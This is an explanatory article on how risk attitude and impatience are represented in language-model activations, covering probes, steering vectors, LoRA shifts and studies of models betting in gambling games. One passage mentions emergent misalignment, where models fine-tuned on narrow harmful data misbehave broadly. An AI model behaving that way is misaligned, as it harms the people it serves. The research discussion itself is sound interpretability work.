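# Activation directions for risk attitude and impatience in language models, and how fine-tuning on choices moves them

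## Risk attitudes, impatience and directions in activations

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. If offered a gamble and a sure sum, it will pick one. Researchers can change which one it picks in two ways. They can add a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Or they can fine-tune it, which means training it further, here on a few hundred short decisions in which the target answer is either always the risky option or always the safe one.

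In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B to take the risky option in invented scenarios. Nothing in the data labelled an option as risky, yet the model could afterwards identify itself as a risk-taker. Wang and colleagues propose that the fine-tuning in effect adds one constant vector to the activations, and that this vector points towards a general concept that the original model already had and used in many other computations. This would explain the self-description. It also suggests that a model trained on risky bets might take more risks with medical treatments or travel plans, because one internal quantity feeds all these decisions. We call this the shared-direction hypothesis. Wang and colleagues call their version "fuzzy", and testing it requires some definitions.

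### Measuring risk attitude and impatience

Risk attitude is how far an agent's choices favour or avoid uncertain outcomes compared with a sure amount equal to their expected value. For example, a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of $50. The agent's certainty equivalent is the sure amount it finds as good as the gamble. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) gives the usual classification: an agent is risk-averse if its certainty equivalent is below the expected value, risk-neutral if the two are equal, and risk-seeking if it is above.

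Expected utility theory can describe a risk attitude with a single number, r. Suppose an agent values x dollars at x^r and ranks gambles by their average value on that scale. A 50% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, is then worth 0.5 × 100^r. Its certainty equivalent c, the sure amount the agent values equally, solves c^r = 0.5 × 100^r, so c = 100 × 0.5^(1/r). This gives $25 at r = 0.5, $50 at r = 1 and about $71 at r = 2.

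Real agents do not fit the formula neatly. People tend to prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but many prefer a 5% chance of $100 to a sure $5, and no single r produces both choices. Zhu and colleagues also found that the gambles preferred by Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a smaller Google model, matched neither expected utility theory nor its best-known psychological alternative, cumulative prospect theory. So r is a convenient way to describe a choice, but there is no reason to expect a model to contain such a number.

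Impatience means valuing a reward less the later it arrives. The common formula is V = reward/(1 + k × delay in days), where V is what the delayed reward is worth now and k is the discount rate. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses k ≈ 0.013 as its human benchmark. At that rate, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/1.39, or about $72, now. An agent with this discount rate needs $1.39 in 30 days to give up $1 today, and some experiments report impatience as this multiplier instead of k.

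People's discount rates vary widely. Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, offered 56 heroin addicts and 60 controls choices between a smaller sum now and $25 to $85 after a week to six months. The addicts' rates averaged twice the controls'. *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management*, the protocol of a clinical trial, gives the typical range of k as 0 to 0.5. At k = 0.5, $100 in 30 days is worth $6.25 now.

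### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change what the model does, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to represent risk attitude.

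Researchers look for a direction, a unit vector in activation space, that represents a feature. The projection of an activation on a direction is the dot product of the two, a single number that measures how far the activation extends that way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) distinguishes weaker and stronger senses in which a direction can represent a feature. In the weakest sense, the feature correlates with the projection in some contexts. Stronger senses require that the same direction serve in every context, that a larger projection mean more of the feature, and that moving along the direction leave other features unchanged. Braun considers it "almost certainly false" that all features of transformer models meet the strong conditions, but sees abundant evidence that some features meet them approximately.

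The standard method for finding a direction is the difference of means. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, ran the model Qwen3-32B on 400 training questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. One question, about planning a project, had one answer about the next 30 days and another about the company's position in ten years. They averaged the activations over the long-term answers, did the same for the short-term ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The method is crude because the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of answers. Mráz and Shenk note that long-term answers may also be more abstract and less urgent, and the resulting vector will include some of that difference.

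### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and activations averaged (4, 5) on risky answers and (1, 1) on safe answers. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The risky average projects to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 and the safe average to 1.4, so the midpoint is 3.9. A rule that labels anything above 3.9 "risky" is a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from activations. Many probes use logistic regression, which chooses its direction to separate the examples well instead of subtracting averages.

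A new activation, (2, 1), projects to 2.0, which is on the safe side. Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activation while the model runs, so h becomes h + c × v, where h is the activation, v is the steering vector and c is the strength. The table shows the results of adding 4 times the direction and of adding a perpendicular vector of the same length.

The last column assumes that the chance of a given choice is a logistic function of the projection, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. This assumption is common, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) starts from it. Here the chance of a risky choice is 1/(1 + e^−(projection − 3.9)).

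| Change to the activation | New activation | Projection | Chance of risky choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 13% |
| Add 4 × (0.6, 0.8) | (4.4, 4.2) | 6.0 | 89% |
| Add 4 × (−0.8, 0.6), perpendicular | (−1.2, 3.4) | 2.0 | 13% |
| Remove the direction | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 2% |

The perpendicular push has no effect on the choice only because behaviour in the example depends on a single projection. In a real model, any large enough push disturbs something, and *Why Steering Works* adds a term for how the effect fades once a push moves activations outside their normal range. A steering experiment therefore needs a random-direction control. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used eight random vectors per model, at the same layers and strengths as the real ones, and counted an effect only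 if it went well beyond those of the random vectors.

Direction removal, in the last row, subtracts the component of an activation h along a unit vector d, giving h − (h · d)d. Kocielnik and colleagues remove d from a steering vector before adding it, to test whether the vector's effect depends on the part it shares with d. They also remove d from the activations at every layer and token, to test whether the computation relies on d at any point, including on components along d that arise only after the steering vector is added. Removal does not make a model neutral. In the example, a projection of zero is below even the safe average, and the model becomes more cautious.

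### Fine-tuning as an added vector

Most of the experiments on choice fine-tuning use LoRA, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* to reduce the computing resources that fine-tuning needs. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For an input x, the layer outputs Wx + BAx. B starts at zero, so the model starts out identical to the original, and any later difference in its behavior comes from the BAx terms.

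Each of those terms is a vector added to the layer's output, so it is natural to compare them with steering. If B and A had rank one, the smallest possible, BAx would be a multiple of the same fixed vector for every input. Wang and colleagues used rank 64, which allows training to add vectors in up to 64 independent directions at a layer. They report that the added vectors nearly all lie along one line, which is a result of the training because the method did not require it.

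The activation shift is the difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. This measure is more general because it works for any kind of fine-tuning.

### Cosine similarity and its chance level

Researchers mostly use cosine similarity to compare a shift with a steering vector or with another shift. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular vectors, to 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

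Whether a cosine is high depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. This follows because, if the space is rotated so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine equals the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives this standard deviation for 384 dimensions, where it is 0.051. In Gemma 3 12B's residual stream, which has 3,840 dimensions, it is about 0.016.

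A cosine of 0.05 in that model is thus three standard deviations from chance, but the two vectors still point in very different directions, since only 0.25% of either one's squared length lies along the other. The chance level also assumes that every direction is equally likely. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so two vectors with no shared meaning might overlap because both follow the directions of greatest variation.

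Plain cosine can also mislead in other ways, and a low value between two risk directions does not prove that they have different functions. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested how well the similarity of two probes predicts whether one works on the other's data. On a set of general language tasks, plain cosine explained 6% of the variation in performance, while a version that gives more weight to the directions in which the data vary explained 94%. The weighted version's advantage is smaller for difference-of-means directions, which are the usual kind in steering work.

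### Four claims inside the hypothesis

The shared-direction hypothesis bundles together four claims:

1. The disposition can be read from a direction: the projection on it predicts how risk-seeking or impatient the model's choices are.
2. Pushing activations along that direction changes the choices.
3. Choice fine-tuning moves activations along it.
4. The same direction does this work across domains, for money as for health or travel.

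A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use that information for the decision at hand. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), pushing a Gemma model either way along a risk-related direction did not change its median wager. Even when reading and steering both work, the best layers for each can differ. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read time preference best at layer 26 of a small Qwen model but steer it best at layers 19 to 22.

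Testing the second claim requires steering the model both ways along the direction and comparing the effects with those of random vectors of equal size. If steering works, adding the vector is sufficient to change choices. The unsteered model may still not rely on the direction, since a large added vector can change choices through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it.

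Testing the third claim requires comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. A shift in activations with a large component along the risk direction is initial evidence, but the component could be a by-product. If it matters, removing it from the fine-tuned model should undo much of the trained behaviour, and adding it to the original model should reproduce that behaviour.

The fourth claim is the hardest to establish, and it is the one that would answer the opening question. Behavioural tests are necessary, because there is nothing to explain unless choices change in a second domain, but they are not sufficient. Training on bets might teach a model to choose whichever option has the larger number in it, and that habit would carry over to many tasks without any concept of risk. Training might also move several separate directions at once, one for each domain. Self-reports are even weaker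 evidence. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the directions that change a model's self-reports about risk-taking are nearly perpendicular to those that change its behaviour, and Wang and colleagues' test for risk relied on self-reports.

Experiments that cross domains would be more informative. One could remove the direction found by fine-tuning on bets from a model fine-tuned on medical choices, then test whether that model's boldness in medical choices disappears. Work on emergent misalignment, the tendency of models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data to misbehave broadly, offers a partial precedent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tunes on different narrow data sets converge on nearly the same direction, but notes that they all started from one released model, so the agreement may not extend to others.

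The answer for risk may well be "partly". Among people, as Kocielnik and colleagues note, a general factor explains only part of the variation in risk-taking, and someone reckless with money can be careful on the road. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar mixture in language models, with a general direction for truth alongside narrower ones for particular kinds of truth. The general direction worked well for detection, but the narrow ones worked better for steering. One possible explanation is that the general direction is only a blend of the narrow ones, and only the narrow ones have causal effects. If the same is true of risk, a probe could find a shared direction in every domain, and the first claim would hold everywhere even though the fourth was false.

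## What probes read about risk, and whether the model uses it

A probe can predict what share of its money a model will bet next without detecting any attitude to risk. For example, the prompt may state the player's balance, and a model that processes the prompt well will represent that number. If the game has a minimum stake, a player who is nearly broke has to bet a large share of the remaining money, so the probe could predict that large share from the balance alone.

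Researchers can rule out some of these shortcuts by adjusting for balance and testing on new prompts. Even then, a probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers also steer the model along the probe's direction to see whether its choices change.

### A readable cue that did not move wagers

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett studied the realization effect, a pattern in human gambling. People who have lost money but not yet paid it tend to take more risk, since another gamble could bring them back to even. Once they have paid, they tend to take less.

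Walsh and Barkett used pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was still open or already settled. The scenarios covered casinos, investments, budgets and other subjects. They recorded the layer-18 activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 756 pairs, and subtracted the average for open outcomes from the average for settled ones to get a direction. On another 756 pairs, the settled prompt had the higher projection on this direction 91% of the time (chance is 50%). The figure was 81% on 324 pairs that ended by asking for a wager or an investment choice, and 93% on 28 pairs that a different model had written. The direction therefore carries information about whether an outcome is settled.

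They then compared the projection with the model's answers, which were a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5. With controls for the prompts' subject and the sums involved, a rise of one standard deviation in the projection went with a wager 5 francs larger, which is indistinguishable from zero. Without those controls the figure was 84 francs, but prompts with high projections also differed in subject and sums. Within matched pairs, the difference in projection correlated at 0.072 with the difference in wagers and at 0.001 with the difference in risk ratings.

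The within-pair test could miss a real effect. If settling a loss moved the projection by about the same amount in every pair, the remaining variation would be mostly noise and would predict nothing even if the model used the cue. Steering tests this more directly. Walsh and Barkett added the direction at strengths from −50 to +150 on 648 prompts, and the median change in each answer was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose slightly in both directions, by 12 francs at −50 and by 7 francs at +50.

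This null result is limited, because the steering targeted whether a loss is settled, which is a cue that shifts human risk-taking and not a risk attitude. Steering along the cue could change Gemma's bets only if those bets depended on the cue. When Walsh and Barkett gave similar scenarios to 25 models without steering, settled losses raised wagers, the opposite of the human pattern. It is also doubtful that the steering changed how Gemma interpreted the scenario. In a rough check, Gemma labeled each outcome as settled or open, and steering by +100 raised the share of "settled" labels only from 14% to 20%. With so small a change, the experiment cannot show much about whether the bets depend on the cue. The steering was also limited to a single layer and token position, and other settings might work better.

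Similar gaps between what probes can read and what steering can change appear outside gambling. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that a probe's confidence on medical questions had no correlation (−0.002) with the effect of steering.

### Reading risk in three gambling games

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to risk attitude by studying how much models bet. Its main game is a slot machine that pays three times the stake 30% of the time, so a player loses ten cents per dollar bet on average. In an investment game, the model chooses between a safe exit and three gambles with the same average loss but different spreads. In the third game, the mystery wheel, the prompt never gives the odds.

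Three indicators measure how a model gambles. Betting aggression is the average share of its balance that the model stakes. Loss chasing is the average proportional rise in that share after a loss, with falls counted as zero, so going from 10% to 15% of the balance scores 0.5. Extreme betting is the fraction of rounds in which the model stakes at least half its balance. All three rose when models could choose their own stakes. Bankruptcies rose from 0.4% to 72% of slot machine games for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from none to 5% for Gemma-2-9B.

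For these two models, Lee and colleagues tested whether activations at the moment of decision predict the indicators. They first passed the layer-22 activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. They then used a linear regression to predict each indicator from 200 selected features. They removed the part of each indicator that balance and round number could predict, so that the regression could not do well by relying on those alone. The table gives the share of the remaining variation that the regression explained in games not used to fit it. A negative value means that its predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

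| Model and game | Betting aggression | Loss chasing | Extreme betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, slot machine | 0.167 | 0.059 | 0.051 |
| Gemma, investment | 0.203 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Gemma, mystery wheel | 0.072 | 0.107 | −0.022 |
| LLaMA, slot machine | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.036 |
| LLaMA, investment | 0.268 | 0.021 | 0.307 |
| LLaMA, mystery wheel | 0.070 | 0.145 | 0.027 |

Most of these values are reliably higher than those from shuffled labels, but they are small. Even the best leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. The easiest indicator to predict changes from game to game.

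Some of the signal duplicates information in the game log. On Gemma's slot machine task, variables from the log alone explained 14.0% of the variation, and adding the sparse features raised this to 20.5%. With a fuller set of 65 log variables, the features added 4.4 percentage points in tests on new games but only 0.2 points in tests on new game states. The raw activations added 5.9 points in both tests, so they contain information that the log lacks, and the sparse features may miss part of it.

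Lee and colleagues next asked whether the three games share one risk signal. For each game, they trained a logistic regression on the activations to distinguish rounds that ended in bankruptcy from rounds in which the model chose to stop. In Gemma, the cosines between the three sets of weights were 0.04, −0.03 and −0.03, so the sets were practically perpendicular. For comparison, cosines between random vectors in Gemma's 3,584-dimensional residual stream have a standard deviation of about 0.017. LLaMA's weights for the slot machine and the investment game had a cosine of 0.04.

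Most classifiers trained on one game also worked on others, which is evidence against the models representing risk separately for each game. Given one bankruptcy round and one stopping round from the mystery wheel, Gemma's slot-machine classifier scored the bankruptcy round higher 92% of the time, where chance is 50%. The other Gemma transfers that Lee and colleagues report ranged from 75% to 88%. In LLaMA, transfer from the slot machine to the investment game reached 65% to 75%, but transfer in the other direction was slightly below chance.

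### Why perpendicular probes can share a signal

A probe's weights depend on noise as well as signal. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and in each of two games both coordinates average 1 higher in risky rounds than in safe rounds. The difference of means is (1, 1) in both games, so the two differences have a cosine of 1. But the noise differs between the games. In the first game, the standard deviation is 0.1 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, and in the second game these values are swapped.

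The best linear classifier puts most of its weight on the steady coordinate. If the noise is normally distributed and the same for both kinds of round, the best weights are w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. When the coordinates vary independently, each weight is that coordinate's difference in averages divided by its variance. The weights are then (100, 1) in the first game and (1, 100) in the second, and their cosine is 200/10,001, or 0.02. The probes are almost perpendicular even though risk moves the activations in the same direction in both games. Yet the first probe still ranks a risky round above a safe one about 76% of the time in the second game. The weighted cosine of Ying and colleagues takes the variation in the data into account, which is why it predicts transfer much better than the plain cosine.

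In real probes, too, the weights point in a different direction from the difference of means. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) trained 150 probes on activations from reasoning tasks. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance of the activations should undo the probe's correction for noise, and the resulting direction had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference of means. The original weights had a median cosine with this direction of only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. They were also less stable than this direction when the training questions changed.

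*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a related problem that arises when a second feature overlaps with truth in activation space. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from that feature and misses the direction for truth, while the difference of means can still find it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter, because it is the best direction for extracting a concept, and the difference of means a pattern, because it is how activations move when the concept changes. A comparison of risk across games should use patterns, so the near-zero cosines between Lee and colleagues' classifiers are weak evidence for or against a shared risk direction.

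Lee and colleagues compared patterns across three games. They took the mean difference between bankruptcy and stopping in each of two games, found the main axis the two differences share, and tested whether it separated bankruptcies from stops in the third. In Gemma's layer 22, the success rate was 80% with the slot machine held out, 74% with the investment game and 52% with the mystery wheel, compared with 61% to 69% for random axes. Adding a second shared axis raised the success rate to 91% for the mystery wheel but lowered it to 60% for the investment game.

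Even this weak overlap between games may have little to do with risk. Players who go bankrupt have a low balance in their last rounds, so an axis that tracks balance would separate the two endings in any game. When Lee and colleagues removed balance from the activations, Gemma's shared axis fell to about 55% on every game, below random axes. LLaMA's stayed at 66% to 67%, compared with 57% to 65% for random axes. In Gemma, bankruptcies in different games may have little in common except a low balance, which could also explain much of the transfer between its classifiers.

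### Directions from the model's own bets

Bankruptcy is a poor label for risk attitude because it depends partly on luck. Lee and colleagues used bet size instead for their steering test. They predicted the stake in each round of the slot machine from the balance and the round number, then ranked rounds by how far the actual stake exceeded the prediction. The new direction was the average activation over the top quarter of rounds minus the average over the bottom quarter. Kocielnik and colleagues also use directions from a model's own choices, in card and balloon tasks.

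Steering along the sparse-feature readout at layer 22 had no effect on bets, so Lee and colleagues searched for the block of six consecutive layers where steering worked best, which was 16 to 21 in Gemma and 14 to 19 in LLaMA. Probing and steering often work best at different layers, as they did for the time-horizon probes of Rios-Sialer and colleagues. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a direction that controls which of two tasks a model picks. Steering along it worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32.

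One unit of steering was 3% of the typical length of an activation. In Gemma, each unit along the new direction raised the average stake by 4.6% of the balance, an effect 4.4 standard deviations above the average for 20 random directions. Removing the direction cut the average stake from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8%, so Gemma's ordinary betting seems to rely on it. The evidence from LLaMA is more limited. The strongest steering had an effect 4.0 standard deviations above the random average, but that comparison used only five random directions. Removing the direction lowered the average stake from 21.1% of the balance to 15.9%.

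The readout direction, taken from the sparse-feature regression for betting aggression, had no comparable effect. In Gemma, each unit added 0.8% of the balance to the stake, well within the range for random directions, and removing the direction made no clear difference in either model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction used to read risk differs from the one that sets the stake.

Their appendix weakens that conclusion. When they fitted a regression for the same indicator to Gemma's raw activations instead of the sparse features, moving along its direction raised the average stake from 3.4% of the balance at −2 units to 20.6% at +3. They did not compare this with random directions, but the slope was about 70% of the slope for the direction derived from high and low bets. The failure therefore seems to come from the sparse features, not from using a predictive direction.

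*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. The paper studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B and found that the sparse features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with the features that drove the model's answers. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the answers flipped up to 27% of answers, while deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%.

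A more general account comes from Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. For a small push, they show that the change in the probability of a concept's words is approximately the product of three quantities:

- capacity, which is how much the push changes the model's output at all;
- responsiveness, which is how much room the context leaves for the concept's words to become more likely;
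- alignment, which is the correlation between the changes that the push causes and the changes that would favour those words.

If any of the three factors is near zero, the effect is too, and if alignment is negative, the push suppresses the concept. Training a probe does not optimize for any of them. In Gemma-2-9B, the output was sensitive to only about 25 directions at a time, 0.7% of the total, and these changed with the context. Mean-difference directions had a modest advantage, with 26% more capacity than probe directions.

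The effect of steering on gambling also depended on context. Each unit of steering had an effect of 3.6% of the balance, which rose to 4.7% when the prompt told Gemma to set itself a target and fell to 2.2% when the prompt told it to maximise its reward.

### One appetite for risk, or several?

The betting directions from the three games resemble one another far more than the classifiers did. In Gemma, the cosines between them were 0.43, 0.57 and 0.67. Lee and colleagues had already adjusted for balance, so running out of money is a less likely explanation for the resemblance. This is the best evidence in their work for a direction that the games share.

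Their steering tests across games gave less clear results. They built one direction for larger bets on the slot machine, one for riskier choices in the investment game, one for spinning the mystery wheel instead of stopping, and a fourth that combined the three. Before testing, they used the angles between directions to predict how steering with each would affect the other games. Seven of the ten main predictions were right, one short of the pass mark they had set. All three wrong predictions were about the mystery wheel, where Gemma already chose to spin in 82% of rounds.

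Some of the successful predictions were negative, though. Pushing Gemma towards larger slot-machine bets made it choose less risky options in the investment game, and pushing it towards riskier investments made its slot-machine bets smaller. Within the investment game, the direction for riskier options and the direction for larger stakes had a cosine of −0.67, whereas a single appetite for risk should have raised both the riskiness of the options and the stakes. In LLaMA, the slot-machine direction raised slot-machine bets, but the directions for the other two games moved choices in those games the wrong way.

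The betting directions may partly encode the size of the number the model is about to write, which could explain the signs that Lee and colleagues found. Gemma's investment menu ran from option 1, the most volatile gamble, to option 4, the safe exit, so a push towards larger numbers would raise bets on the slot machine and make the safe exit more likely in the investment game. Repeating the test with the menu reversed would show whether this is right. Alternatively, Gemma might offset a larger stake by choosing a milder gamble, in which case reversing the menu should change little.

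A similar ambiguity affects a study in which a probe's weights did steer choices. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B choose between a sure 50 tokens of game currency and a 50% chance of a prize that varied from trial to trial. They trained a logistic-regression probe to predict whether the model gambled, and the probe was 82% accurate on held-out trials. Without steering, the model switched to the gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens. Fan and colleagues could move this switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens by adding the probe's direction at different strengths, usually landing within a few tokens of their target.

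This is fine control over a risky choice, and it shows that probe weights can sometimes steer a model. But only the prize varied between trials, and the model gambled when the prize was large, so a probe for gambling would also detect large prizes. Steering might have made the model treat a prize of 40 tokens as larger without making it more willing to take risks. Fan and colleagues compared the probe with prompting and with sparse features, but not with random directions. Varying the odds and the sure amount as well as the prize would help distinguish a change in risk attitude from a change in how large the prize appears.

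## Steering choices between gambles

Zhu and colleagues built a steering vector for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct from the model's choices between gambles in which the prizes stayed fixed and the odds varied. They report that the vector changed which gambles the model picked, how risky it rated activities such as bungee jumping, and what it wrote about them. A single vector with all three effects would be good evidence for a general risk direction, but whether they found one depends on what the vector measures and where in the model they added it.

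### Sampling preferences with a chain of choices

Each gamble pays $0, $50 or $100, so its three probabilities describe it completely. The procedure is:

1. Present two gambles in random order and ask the model to choose A or B.
2. Keep the gamble that the model chose and discard the other.
3. Draw new probabilities at random, with every combination equally likely, and offer the resulting gamble against the previous winner. The prompt does not mention earlier choices.
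4. Repeat until the model has made 3,000 choices.

The gambles the model successively chooses form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before. Zhu and colleagues assume that the model switches from the current gamble z to a new gamble z′ with probability π(z′)/(π(z) + π(z′)), where π(z) is a positive number that measures the model's preference for z. This formula is called the Barker acceptance rule in physics and Luce's choice rule in psychology.

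Suppose z offers a 20% chance of $100 and a 60% chance of $50, while z′ offers a 50% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of $50. If the model's preference π is three times as high for z′ as for z, the model switches from z to z′ with probability 3/(1 + 3), or 75%, and from z′ to z with probability 25%. Suppose the chain is at z and is offered z′ 100 times, and is at z′ and is offered z 300 times. About 75 moves go each way, so the 1:3 ratio is stable. The same holds for every pair, and in the long run the chain spends time at each gamble in proportion to π. Zhu and colleagues could therefore estimate π from the gambles the chain had visited, and they smoothed the result into a density over all possible gambles.

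The rule requires consistent odds. A model that picks X over Y at 3 to 1, and Y over Z at 2 to 1, must pick X over Z at 6 to 1. The procedure does not ensure that Gemma's choices meet this requirement, and Zhu and colleagues assume that they do without testing it. The method also needs some randomness in the choices, because a model that always chose the gamble it ranked higher would get stuck on the best one it had been shown.

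### From preferences to a vector

To get matching activations, Zhu and colleagues showed Gemma one gamble at a time and asked it to say in one word how appealing the gamble was. They then predicted the density from the activations at each layer using Lasso, a least-squares regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to exactly zero. Each layer's weights, scaled to length 1, are its steering vector.

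The density reflects expected value as well as risk attitude. People prefer a 90% chance of $100 to a 10% chance whatever their attitude to risk. A risk-neutral agent, which ranks gambles purely by expected value, would still produce a density that rises towards a certain $100, and the regression would still return a vector. To isolate risk attitude, one could compare gambles with the same expected value, such as a sure $50 and a coin flip between $100 and nothing. One could also subtract the part of the density that expected value predicts, much as Lee and colleagues adjusted bets for the player's balance. Zhu and colleagues used the unadjusted density, so their vector may track how attractive a gamble is overall rather than attitude to its risk.

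They compared this chain vector with two alternatives. For a price vector, they asked Gemma for the most it would pay, out of $100, to play each gamble, treated the answer as its certainty equivalent, and ran the same regression on it. This has the same weakness, since a risk-neutral agent's certainty equivalent is the expected value. For a word vector, they took the average difference in activations between 20 words such as "danger", "hazard" and "gamble" and 19 words such as "safety", "guarantee" and "prudence".

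### Four classic gambles

The main test used four choices from research on human decisions. Two were from the first section: an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000, and a 5% chance of $100 or a sure $5. The other two replaced the gains with losses, which typically reverses people's preferences.

Zhu and colleagues added each vector at every token, scaled by multipliers from −900 to +900, and measured the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", rescaled to sum to 1. They define steerability as the probability of choosing the risky option at +900 minus the probability at −900, averaged over the four gambles. For example, a vector that gave a probability of 30% at −900 and 80% at +900 on every gamble would have a steerability of 0.5. At their best layers, the chain and price vectors made Gemma more risk-seeking when added in one direction and more risk-averse in the other, but the word vector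 had little effect.

The result could partly reflect a preference for the letter A. In the sample prompt for this test, the gamble is option A and the sure amount is option B. Zhu and colleagues say they randomised the order in the chain, but don't say whether they did so in the test. If the gamble was always A, any vector that favoured the letter A would appear to make the model risk-seeking. The best layers for steering choices were 39 for the chain and price vectors and 41 for the word vector, out of Gemma's 42, so the push comes just before the model produces its answer. When Lee and colleagues steered the same model's bets, they found the largest effects much earlier, at layers 16 to 21.

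Zhu and colleagues also chose each best layer by how well steering worked there on the same four gambles they used to report the effect, which inflates the result. If the vectors had only arbitrary side effects, independent across layers and scattered around zero, the best of 42 layers would still show an effect about 2.2 standard deviations above zero on average. Effects in neighbouring layers are probably related, so the true inflation is likely smaller. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their layer by how well a probe predicted choices on held-out trials.

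The strength of a push of 900 is also hard to judge, because Zhu and colleagues do not report the typical length of an activation. A very strong push might stop the model from giving a sensible answer, and the rescaled probabilities would hide this. If "A" had a 0.2% chance and "B" a 0.1% chance, the test would record a 67% preference for A. Lee and colleagues guarded against this by discarding any strength at which too few replies contained a readable bet. Gemma still wrote fluent sentences when Zhu and colleagues applied ±900 at the final layer, but the same push could be more disruptive in early layers, where activations are usually shorter.

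### Perceiving risk and liking it

Risk perception is how dangerous an agent thinks something is, and risk attitude is how willing the agent is to accept a given level of danger. A skydiver can rate the sport as very dangerous and jump anyway, while someone else may avoid motorways only because they overestimate the chance of a crash.

A single choice cannot distinguish a change in r from a change in how the agent treats probabilities. Under the formula from the first section, an agent with r = 0.5 values a 50% chance of $100 at $25. Raising r to 1 doubles this certainty equivalent to $50. Leaving r at 0.5 but making the agent treat the 50% chance as 71% also raises it to about $50, since 100 × 0.71² is about 50. Choices at other odds can distinguish the two changes. The original agent values a 10% chance of $100 at $1. Raising r to 1 increases this to $10, while inflating all probabilities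 by the same factor as before increases it to only about $2.

Zhu and colleagues' second test measured risk perception by asking Gemma to rate, from 1 to 7, the riskiness of 150 real-world behaviours, including betting on horses, heavy drinking and plagiarism. A vector could make Gemma more willing to take risks without changing these ratings.

All three vectors moved the ratings. With positive steering, the chain vector clearly beat the word vector (t = 88.95 in a paired test over the 150 behaviours) but only narrowly beat the price vector (t = 2.41, where about 2 is the usual threshold for significance). With negative steering, the chain vector beat both, but the word vector beat the price vector (t = 16.70). This contradicts Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that both behaviour-based vectors consistently outperformed the word vector. It makes sense that the word vector did better here, because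 it contrasts words for risk with words for safety, and the ratings measure how risky a behaviour seems.

In the third test, Zhu and colleagues steered Gemma's final layer while the model completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam…". Positive steering with the chain vector produced milder verdicts, such as "a minor offense", and negative steering produced more condemnation. The test measures a mix of risk perception and moral judgement, since the model can call exam cheating "wrong" without indicating whether it is dangerous. It does not measure whether the model would take the risk itself.

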